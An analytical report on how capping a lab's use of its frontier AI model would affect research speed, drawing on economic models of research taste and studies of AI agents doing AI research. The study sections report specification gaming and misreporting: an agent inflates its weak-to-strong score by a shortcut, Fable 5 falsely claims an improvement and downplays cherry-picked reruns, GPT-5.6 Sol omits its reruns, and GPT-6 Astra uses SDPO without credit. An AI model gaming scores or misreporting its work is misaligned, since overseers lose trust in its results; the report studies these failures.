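AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. A year feels like 50 years to them, and each chip seems 50 times slower.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If SlowCorp achieves that much less than NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should achieve more than NormalCorp by a similar factor, at least ten and more likely twenty. Otherwise today's researchers would happen to be at exactly the point where more labor stops helping. Slower and less able beings with the same chips could also conclude that more labor wouldn't help them, and they would be wrong.

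One critic replied that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them. Today's methods developed around today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had SlowCorp's ratio would have automated its searches and arranged its training runs to finish in a day, so it would do much better than a company that suddenly got too many chips, though no one knows how much better. Others objected that SlowCorp can't finish a long training run in a week just by adding chips. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore this by imagining that SlowCorp's equipment is also 50 times faster, which people found hard to do.

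The symmetry also fails in the production function with ρ = −0.4, where cutting labor 250-fold (SlowCorp's loss in time and numbers) makes research 57 times slower, but raising it 2,500-fold makes research only 5 times faster. So someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would barely speed up. This requires labor and chips to be roughly in balance today, and the fact that laboratories spend heavily on both is some evidence that they are.

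The two sides nearly agree about what happens when a laboratory loses researchers, which is the case that matters under a cap. Losing most of the good researchers does great damage if they were previously in balance with the chips. But SlowCorp loses researcher speed, numbers and quality together, whereas a cap reduces only the number of copies of the best model.

### More researchers at the same time

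Losing workers slows research less than losing the same factor of speed, because of the parallelization penalty. In the discussion of the three companies, one commenter used an exponent of 0.4, which matches the Stockfish estimate in *GATE* and was about the harshest the commenter had heard of. With that exponent, 50 times as many workers provide about 5 times the labor (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8), while workers who think 50 times as fast provide the full 50 times.

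By the same arithmetic, a cap slows progress less than proportionally. If the frontier instances did all the research and chips were plentiful, halving their number would slow progress by 24%, and cutting it to a tenth would slow it by 60%. Fewer, faster sessions are also better than more, slower ones. If the laboratory doubles the sessions on machines that are already full, the extra sessions multiply effective labor by 2^0.4 = 1.32, but each session runs at half speed, so effective labor falls by a third overall.

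Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that even a constant exponent overstates how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It implies that enough researchers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, when in fact someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the number of researchers available and the number that current tools can coordinate, which rises as the tools improve. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion takes longer or never starts.

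Two things limit the number of useful researchers. First, some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. In the pipeline, where an experiment takes 20 hours, twenty experiments that each build on the last take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, however many chips the laboratory buys. Second, researchers have to coordinate. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, which makes coordination easier, but they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory with several kinds of worker model may therefore have a small advantage.

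Trammell does not estimate where the limit lies, and notes that hardly anyone has studied it. One possible test is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, and see when extra agents stop helping.

### Matching the cap to the chips

Suppose the laboratory in the pipeline has 38,400 chips for experiments, and an average experiment occupies 64 of them for ten hours, or 640 chip-hours. It can then finish 38,400/640 = 60 experiments an hour. If each needs one frontier hour, 60 fully used frontier instances are enough, or perhaps 65 to keep the queues short. A cap of 100 costs nothing. In general,

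frontier instances needed = (experiment chips ÷ chip-hours per experiment) × frontier hours per experiment.

Better workers still help a laboratory in this position, because failed attempts waste chip time. With a rework rate of 40%, its 60 experiments an hour yield 36 accepted results. Cutting the rate to 20% raises that to 48 with the same chips and cap.

The 40 idle instances may also be useful. If a frontier instance spends 15 more minutes on each experiment, watching the early results and stopping runs that have clearly failed, it might save a quarter of the chip time. The laboratory could then run 80 experiments an hour at 1.25 frontier hours each, which takes 100 instances. The cap would then be binding again, and a looser one might allow further savings. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much there is to gain. One thought that people already choose experiments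 well and that noise in the results limits any improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better selection could help a lot.

Buying more chips can also make the cap, rather than experiments, the limit on the laboratory's pace. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the laboratory's experiment chips grow at that rate and its experiments stay the same size, it can run 100 an hour after about six months and 156 after a year. From the sixth month on, the cap limits its pace unless frontier time per experiment falls to 38 minutes by the end of the first year and 15 minutes by the end of the second.

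But experiments may need more compute over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If useful experiments have to grow at the same rate, then after a year 2.6 times the chips will run only about 35 experiments an hour, and the laboratory will need fewer frontier instances than before. So whether a fixed cap becomes tighter or looser over time also depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right.

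Small experiments have the opposite effect. People who expect a high ceiling place most of their hope in them, because they let a laboratory learn more from the same chips. If the average experiment used 8 chips for one hour, the laboratory could run 4,800 an hour. Spending even two minutes of frontier time on each would keep 160 frontier instances busy, well over the cap. A laboratory that gets around its shortage of chips this way will run short of frontier instances instead, unless its workers can decide for themselves which small experiments to run and what the results mean.

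## Research taste against experiment volume in the AI Futures Model

The production functions above count choosing an experiment and coding it as the same kind of labor, which implies that a laboratory can make up for poor judgment by adding programmers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the organization behind AI 2027, separates the two. Coding labor affects how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much it gets out of each one. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* makes a similar division, defining a superhuman coder by its skill at implementing experiments but not at thinking them up or ranking them.

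Under a cap, the workers would do most of the coding, and the frontier model would supply most of the research taste. The AI Futures Model can therefore give a rough idea of what a laboratory loses when taste is the scarce input.

### From coders and chips to progress

The model first adds up the coding that people and AI systems do, and then applies a parallelization penalty by raising the total to a power of about 0.5. A hundred times as many coders therefore count for as much as coders who work ten times as fast. Experiment compute has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of 0.65. If every quantity is relative to today's level,

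L = (coding labor)^0.5 and C = (experiment compute)^0.65.

These combine into experiment throughput X, through the same kind of formula that Forethought used:

X = [αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. Taste, T, then multiplies the result, and the growth of software efficiency S follows from

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X.

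The exponent β sets how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. Research taste, T, is 1 for the median researcher, and a researcher with T = 2 learns as much from 50 experiments as the median researcher does from 100.

In the model, human researchers' taste follows a bell curve on a multiplicative scale. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies the gain by about 1.5. AI taste is measured on the same scale and rises with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the laboratory's taste is the average of the remaining researchers' taste.

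### More coders or better taste

If a laboratory gets ten times the coding labor but no more chips, and the two inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5), research becomes 1.7 times faster. Here L = 10^0.5 = 3.16, and 3.16^(−0.155) = 0.837. The average of that and the unchanged compute term, 1, is 0.918, and 0.918^(−1/0.155) = 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for other changes.

| Change | Research speeds up by a factor of |
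|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labor | 1.7 |
| 100 times the coding labor | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times the coding labor | 4.5 |
| Unlimited coding labor | 88 |
| 10 times the experiment chips | 2.0 |
| 10 times the coding labor and 10 times the chips | 3.7 |
| Median taste to the 99.9th percentile | 3.7 |

Improving research taste from the median to the top human level gives the same gain as having both ten times as many coders and ten times as many chips. To get that gain from coders alone, the laboratory would need about 370 times as many.

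Equal weights probably overstate the value of extra coders. The modelers' 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times, with a geometric midpoint of about 20. With ρ unchanged, a ceiling of 20 implies a weight of 0.63 on compute. A tenfold increase in coders then makes research 1.5 times faster, and matching the speedup from top taste would take about 6,600 times as many coders. The tenfold increase makes research 1.1 times faster at the low end of the range and 1.9 times faster at the high end, so top taste speeds up research more across the whole range.

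But adding workers is easier than improving taste. A laboratory with enough chips can start ten times as many worker instances in an afternoon, and even 370 times as many is conceivable with AI, but it can't get a model with better taste on demand. Because taste multiplies throughput, a laboratory also gains more from better taste when it already has many workers. With 1,000 times the coders and top human taste, research would go about 17 times faster.

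### Which numbers are guesses

AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The estimate of how quickly AI taste improves draws on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various other measures. The throughput parameters come from judgments about hypothetical cases, such as how much a laboratory would slow down with a tenth of its experiment chips. A survey with 12 respondents gives some support to the assumption that each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, up to the level of the best human researchers. Beyond that level, the model extrapolates until taste nears an assumed limit. Taste nine standard deviations above the median would be about 50 times the median, and nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist.

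Large salary gaps between AI researchers are weak evidence of large gaps in taste. The best-known researchers at leading laboratories earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains that a small advantage in ability can produce an enormous difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and quantity can't replace quality. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. A hundredfold pay gap is therefore compatible with a twofold or threefold gap in taste.

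Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, has since raised two of the taste parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports these medians. The slope is how fast AI taste improves as effective compute grows.

| | Top taste relative to median | Taste slope |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, before August | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Eli Lifland, August | 4 | 2.3 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
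| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 |

Lifland and Halstead based their figures partly on a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo changed neither of his figures, because his slope was already higher than theirs and his multiplier was very similar. Multipliers of 4 or more slightly increase the advantage of taste over volume. The August version also simulates training runs, because a better algorithm improves the laboratory's best model only once someone has trained a model with it. This makes the predicted acceleration somewhat slower, and also makes it possible to estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute.

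Unlike the AI Futures Model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, does not model research taste separately. It has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves. In Kwa's model, ten times the labor with the same chips multiplies research output by 1.2 to 2.2, a range that includes the figure of 1.7 above.

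Kwa also sets ρ to zero, which removes the ceiling, and argues that this hardly matters because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question. The formula above supports this for moderate changes. With ρ = 0, it gives 1.78 instead of 1.73 for ten times the coders, and 5.6 instead of 4.5 even for a thousand times as many.

The simpler model leaves out taste, but it can still predict when AI will do nearly all research tasks. Kwa does not use it to predict how fast progress goes after that, because superhuman taste could then make research far more efficient. That later period matters more here, since a capped laboratory has already handed most of its coding to workers. It may also be close. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027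 if nobody deliberately slows down. In the model, this is an AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding and has the taste of its best human researcher.

### Whether improving taste can sustain itself

Better taste speeds up research, research improves the software, and better software produces AI with better taste. If this loop alone, with no extra chips or coding labor, makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, the AI Futures Project calls the result a *taste-only singularity*.

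With the median values from December 2025, doubling software efficiency improves AI taste by a factor of 2^0.248 = 1.19. But keeping the same growth rate after that doubling takes 2^0.315 = 1.24 times the research effort. The improvement in taste is slightly less than needed, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. But the loop accelerated in 38% of the simulations.

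The August figures shift this balance. If everything else stayed at the December medians, Lifland's new values would make each doubling take only about 7% longer than the last, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's would make each take about 10% less time. Three people who built the model together thus have estimates that differ on whether successive doublings slow down or speed up, because of modest differences between two numbers that are largely judgments.

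As in Tadepalli's model, a cap slows research but does not move this line, as long as the worker models stay a fixed distance behind the frontier model. In that case, the cap only lowers the laboratory's research taste by a constant factor.

### How far behind the workers are

The factor of 3.7 compares a median person with an exceptional one. A capped laboratory needs to know the gap between its frontier model and its workers, which could be much smaller. In the December version, a model with ten times the effective compute has 10^0.248 = 1.8 times the taste.

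Kwa's model assumes that, in early 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, a frontier model has 13^0.248 = 1.9 times the taste of a worker model one year older. With the August slopes and multipliers, the ratio would be between 2.1 and 2.6.

A worker can also be much better at coding than at choosing experiments. In the December version, Kokotajlo noted that when AI multiplied coding labor by ten, even after the parallelization penalty, it had only the research taste of a median AI company researcher.

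### Averaging taste or setting directions

Averaging makes exceptional researchers count for very little. If three people in a laboratory of 1,000 have a taste of 3.7 and the rest have a taste of 1, those three supply about 1% of the total. An early critic of the model objected that such people count for far more because they set the direction for everyone else. The modelers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time. A faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each researcher controls, which would make the model much more complicated.

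Epoch AI gives an example in which hiring more researchers barely helps. A laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good one from two. Additional very good researchers find the same two insights. The exceptional researcher's taste is only 1.5 times better, but to match it with very good researchers, the laboratory would need enough chips for fifteen experiments.

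This favors letting a small frontier group choose the experiments, but the group can plan only a limited number. Suppose the pipeline's 100 frontier instances only plan, taking half an hour per plan, while workers review the results. The instances can then plan 200 experiments an hour. The laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 an hour, so its workers choose the other 800. With a frontier taste of 3.7 and a worker taste of 1, average taste is 0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.54. Without the cap it would be 3.7, so the cap makes research 2.4 times slower.

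That calculation assumes every experiment needs its own plan from the frontier model. If most of the model's advantage comes from choosing research directions, 200 decisions an hour could easily cover all 1,000 experiments. The table shows how much a cap would slow research under different assumptions. In the middle row, choosing directions accounts for half the advantage on a multiplicative scale, so with a gap of 3.7 it is worth a factor of √3.7 ≈ 1.9.

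| How frontier taste reaches the experiments | Frontier taste 3.7 times worker taste | Frontier taste 1.9 times worker taste |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, covering 200 of 1,000 | 2.4 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
| Through directions, which account for half the advantage | 1.9 times slower | 1.4 times slower |
| Through directions, which account for all of it | No slower | No slower |

Taste may need relatively little computing power, judging by the model's definitions. AI Futures Project allows an AI 5% of a company's compute to replace all the company's coders, but only 1% to match its best researcher's taste, because people currently spend more time coding than choosing experiments. But these percentages are stipulated, and nobody has measured how much compute a frontier model would need.

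### One plan for thousands of workers

In the most favorable case, one plan keeps many workers busy. Suppose a frontier instance spends 10 hours planning 5,000 experiments, and each experiment occupies one worker for 20 hours. The plan then takes 100,000 worker hours to carry out, so the frontier share is about 0.01%. A hundred frontier instances finish ten such plans an hour, enough for 10 × 5,000 × 20 = 1 million workers. Almost any laboratory would run out of chips before it reached this cap.

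The weakness of this arrangement is that all 5,000 experiments depend on an idea the frontier instance produced before there were any results. If the first fifty show that the idea is wrong, the other 4,950 are mostly wasted.

The laboratory could instead run the experiments in four rounds of 1,250 and have a frontier instance spend an hour revising the plan after each round. That takes 14 frontier hours instead of 10, and the cap still leaves room for about 700,000 workers. The main drawback is that the program takes at least 80 hours instead of 20. If later experiments depend on earlier ones, a laboratory may well want the slower version. In Parameter Golf, the frontier model's advice helped only during the work, which also favors the slower version.

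The frontier model can therefore set research direction using very few of its capped hours, provided that it can absorb 1,250 results in an hour. That depends on how well the workers summarize the results and on whether the frontier model can judge experiments it has only read about.

### Taste as something researchers learn

In the AI Futures Model, AI research taste rises with effective compute, much as general ability does. Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, thinks this overlooks where taste comes from. In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, which researchers gain mostly by running experiments in their own field. Sourbut argues that good reasoning helps a researcher choose better experiments and reach a result sooner, but that even the fastest and best reasoner in the world would have to experiment to discover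 anything new.

Sourbut compares taste to capital, which a laboratory builds up and which loses value over time. Good intuitions go out of date as a field moves on, and in a field as fast as AI this can happen very quickly. *Research is exploration*, Sourbut's reply to a summary of the AI Futures Model, concludes from this that the number of experiments is crucial, along with how much a researcher learns from each. It also suggests that thinking longer about a plan brings sharply diminishing returns until new results come in.

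If this is right, volume and taste are not really alternatives. In the calculation above, ten times the coders made research 1.7 times faster. If the extra results also improved the laboratory's taste by 20%, research would be about 2 times faster (1.7 × 1.2). A laboratory that cut back its workers to give the frontier model more chips might make better choices this month but worse ones next year, because it would have fewer results to learn from.

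The argument helps a capped laboratory only if the results reach the model that chooses the experiments. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frontier model starts with 1.9 times the workers' taste, and that without new results this advantage shrinks to its square root every six months. It would be 1.4 after six months and 1.2 after a year. The cap would then seem to matter very little, because the laboratory's best model would be hardly better than its workers at choosing experiments.

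Secure enclaves need not cause this, because their strictest limits apply to data going out, and experiment results have to come in. Reading the results uses frontier capacity, however. If the laboratory runs 1,000 experiments an hour and each comes with a 2,000-token summary, the frontier instances have to read 2 million tokens an hour, a modest amount compared with the 18 million they can write. If the full record of an experiment is 200,000 tokens, reading 2 million tokens would cover only ten experiments. The frontier model would therefore receive only summaries of most of the laboratory's work, and Sourbut points out that people usually learn less from reading about research than from doing it.

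AI systems have an advantage over people here, since one instance can pass its observations directly to others. A laboratory could also train its next frontier model on the full records of all the workers' experiments, without summarizing them first. But that knowledge would be available only once the next model was trained, and some of it may be out of date by then.

*You can't skip exploration* also supports the division of labor that a cap requires. The abilities to propose experiments, refine them, run them and interpret the results need not belong to the same mind, and human organizations already divide them up. Sourbut adds that these abilities work better together when they are well matched. A frontier model that plans for workers it rarely observes may ask for experiments they can't run properly, or miss an unexpected result that a researcher running the experiment would have followed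 up.

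## Tests of whether many attempts can replace good judgment

A laboratory whose workers choose experiments badly can still make progress by trying far more ideas, as long as it can identify the good ones. A computer program can do this in minutes for some research problems, but others require days of reading by an expert. A laboratory whose use of the strongest model is capped would have to use some of its limited hours with that model for this reading.

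### Search with an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system that relies on an automatic score. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores programs. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to them. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and only the best working ones go back into the database. The database also preserves some variety, for example by letting several populations of programs evolve separately, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

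The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, to produce many proposals, and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones. Together they found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, when the best known method had needed 49 since 1969. They also sped up part of Gemini's own training code, which shortened the training by about 1%.

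DeepMind then tested the system with only the small model. On two problems, faster matrix multiplication and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one, it did clearly worse than the pair of models on the same computing budget. Even though each proposal could be scored exactly, many proposals from the small model did not fully replace a few good ones.

The strong model seems to add more on harder problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems, compares a strong model with one that costs less than a tenth as much. On an easy problem, many runs with the cheap model were the least expensive way to beat the published result. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only strong models did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because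 different models produce different approaches.

Later systems have made this kind of search widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and reports good results for the money with open-weight models.

### Agents working toward a target

Agents can do more of the research cycle than propose changes to a program. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training code of a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand.

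A success rate below 3% would be far too low for the pipeline, where reviewing 700 results would take 350 frontier hours. Karpathy's agent needed no reviewer, because a short training run showed whether each change had helped. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have cut a similar training job from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, or about 4% per record. The agent's speedup over two days therefore equaled that of two or three average records, although its starting code had probably been less optimized.

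Anthropic gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a more ambitious problem, *weak-to-strong training*, in which researchers try to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with perfect labels, reaching 70% with the weak teacher's labels recovers half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

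People tuning known methods had reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97, at a cost of $22 per agent-hour, according to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* (2026), a summary of the study. Without guidance, agents tended to converge on a few ideas. When each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as combining two existing approaches, they explored 11 families of methods. A frontier model could write nine such directions in a minute or two, so this kind of guidance would use very little of the model's capped usage.

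The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, when the best claimed record was 2,600. They were given the training script and a rulebook, were told that a better method existed, and had to find everything else themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list this among several scored tasks on which agents have beaten expert humans.

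A stronger model still helps on these tasks. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time it takes one chip to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

Vals AI's *RSI Index* covers newer models. In one task, a model has 24 hours and one powerful chip to write a program that compresses a body of text. The score is the combined size of the compressed text and everything needed to unpack it, in bits per byte of the original, so lower is better. NNCP, an existing compressor that Vals AI uses as a reference, scores 1.2435.

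| Model | Bits per byte | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.2505 | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3120 | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.3476 | $113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3560 | $274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3748 | $113 |

For about the price of one Fable 5.2 run, a laboratory could buy four runs with Gemini 4 Argon and keep the best. To match Fable 5.2, the best result of the four would have to be 7% smaller than Gemini 4 Argon's result in the table. The published scores don't show how much results vary between runs of the same model, so it is unclear whether four runs would be enough.

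### What goes into a score

Someone has to write the evaluator, and doing so can take a lot of judgment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent many months working out which hidden constraints to add and exactly what to reward before the search gave valid solutions.

Searching with an evaluator lets a capped laboratory use the frontier model at the start of the project instead of in each experiment. If a frontier instance spends 100 hours on an evaluator and the search then tries 2,000 candidates, each candidate takes three minutes of frontier time, compared with an hour per experiment in the pipeline. If the search tries only 100 candidates, each also takes an hour, so the laboratory saves no frontier time.

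Agents also find ways to raise a score without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of Anthropic's task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and trained the strong model on that answer instead of using the weak teacher. This raised the score without any weak-to-strong training. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* reports that limiting how often agents could submit results did not prevent such tricks and only made the agents more strategic.

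A real improvement may also fail to carry over to other settings. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics data but only 0.47 on coding. Anthropic then used its production training system to try the method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had developed the method on two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and any method that worked on those two scored well.

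One of Forethought's interviewees described this problem, in which results from small experiments turn out to be wrong for large models. A laboratory can retest the best few candidates at full size, but each retest takes far more chips than the original trial, and someone has to choose which candidates to retest.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied how agents do when no program can grade their work. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question is about the structure of the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other is how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was trained on.

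For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for chips, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the engineering had gone well. The agents carried out hundreds of experiments and fixed their own machine problems, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents did not lack ideas either, as both reviewers thought the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own.

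The agents went wrong in deciding what their experiments meant and what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tested a few signals on small datasets, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis and dropped ideas after weak tests, so they ended up with their least interesting ideas.

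More experiments did not correct these mistakes. The personas agent used many of its chip hours to confirm a negative finding on several more models, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They could have made many more attempts but didn't recognize that their work needed more.

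The agents could also ask for reviews of their drafts, including from a session of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later named, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but continued in the same research direction.

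This may be the most useful result for a capped laboratory. If models recognize bad research more easily than they avoid producing it, a frontier instance that can stop a project would be more useful than one that only comments on it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate, and Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the AI reviews were.

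The study's main weakness is that it covers only two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for taking a particular side in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work, so they sought out collaborators who disagreed with them.

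### When the score is slow and noisy

Epoch AI ran a test in which scoring an attempt required training a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a *post-training* method, a way to improve a model after its initial training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

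On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline. However, it made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did.

Both models reran almost identical training runs when they made little progress, and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

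Suppose a method has no effect and each run's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the best of 10 runs will look about 1.5 points better than the baseline, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points better. When scores are noisy, more attempts produce more impressive false discoveries. Owen and Bye concluded that people have to check all of the AI's work carefully. Under a cap, much of that checking would fall to the frontier model.

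Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model still fell short of the original result. So even a model that has the right idea can fail to make it work or drop it too early, much as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned hypotheses after weak tests.

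Conference review scores are noisy too. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. This makes it hard to interpret a 2025 workshop result in which one of three manuscripts by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold.

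In the successful cases, a program could check fairly reliably, and with little computation, whether an attempt had worked. Differences between the models don't explain the pattern. Opus 4.6 succeeded at weak-to-strong research, where attempts were scored, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed on open questions that had no score. Fable 5 beat the record in the image-classifier contest but made no improvement in Epoch AI's test.

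But the tasks also differed in other ways. Karpathy's agent could add up 20 small gains, while Epoch AI asked for a single method as good as a published innovation. Many small gains may be easier to find than one large one, however good the score is. A fair test would give the same problem to agents with and without an easily computed score, and none of these studies did so.

The evidence for failure comes from only two unpublished papers and one training method. The main runs used Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, all of which have successors. It is unclear how much of a leading laboratory's work resembles the tasks on which the attempts failed. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress wherever results are easy to verify, such as making AI systems run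 more efficiently, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

### Choosing between ideas before testing them

A laboratory without a score that is quick and easy to compute can still try to sort good ideas from bad ones before using chips to test them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well models do this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

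Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Before the discussions, though, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether they were right.

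*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months, instead of by opinion. Its 38 papers date from early 2024 and are about training language models by trial and error. Models saw short summaries of two papers' core ideas at a time and had to choose the better project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models were all about equally bad at this. These are 2025 models, and the benchmark's creators acknowledge that citations are a poor measure of how much a paper helped the field.

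A simple calculation shows what a judge of a given accuracy is worth to a laboratory that generates many ideas and keeps only one. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's rating is the true quality plus random error. Let *r* be the correlation between rating and quality. The chance that the judge puts two random ideas in the right order is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to *r* = 0.75, and 60% to *r* = 0.31. If the judge picks the idea it rates highest from *n* ideas, that idea's quality is on average *r* times as far above the mean as that of a perfect judge's pick. The table gives this distance in standard deviations.

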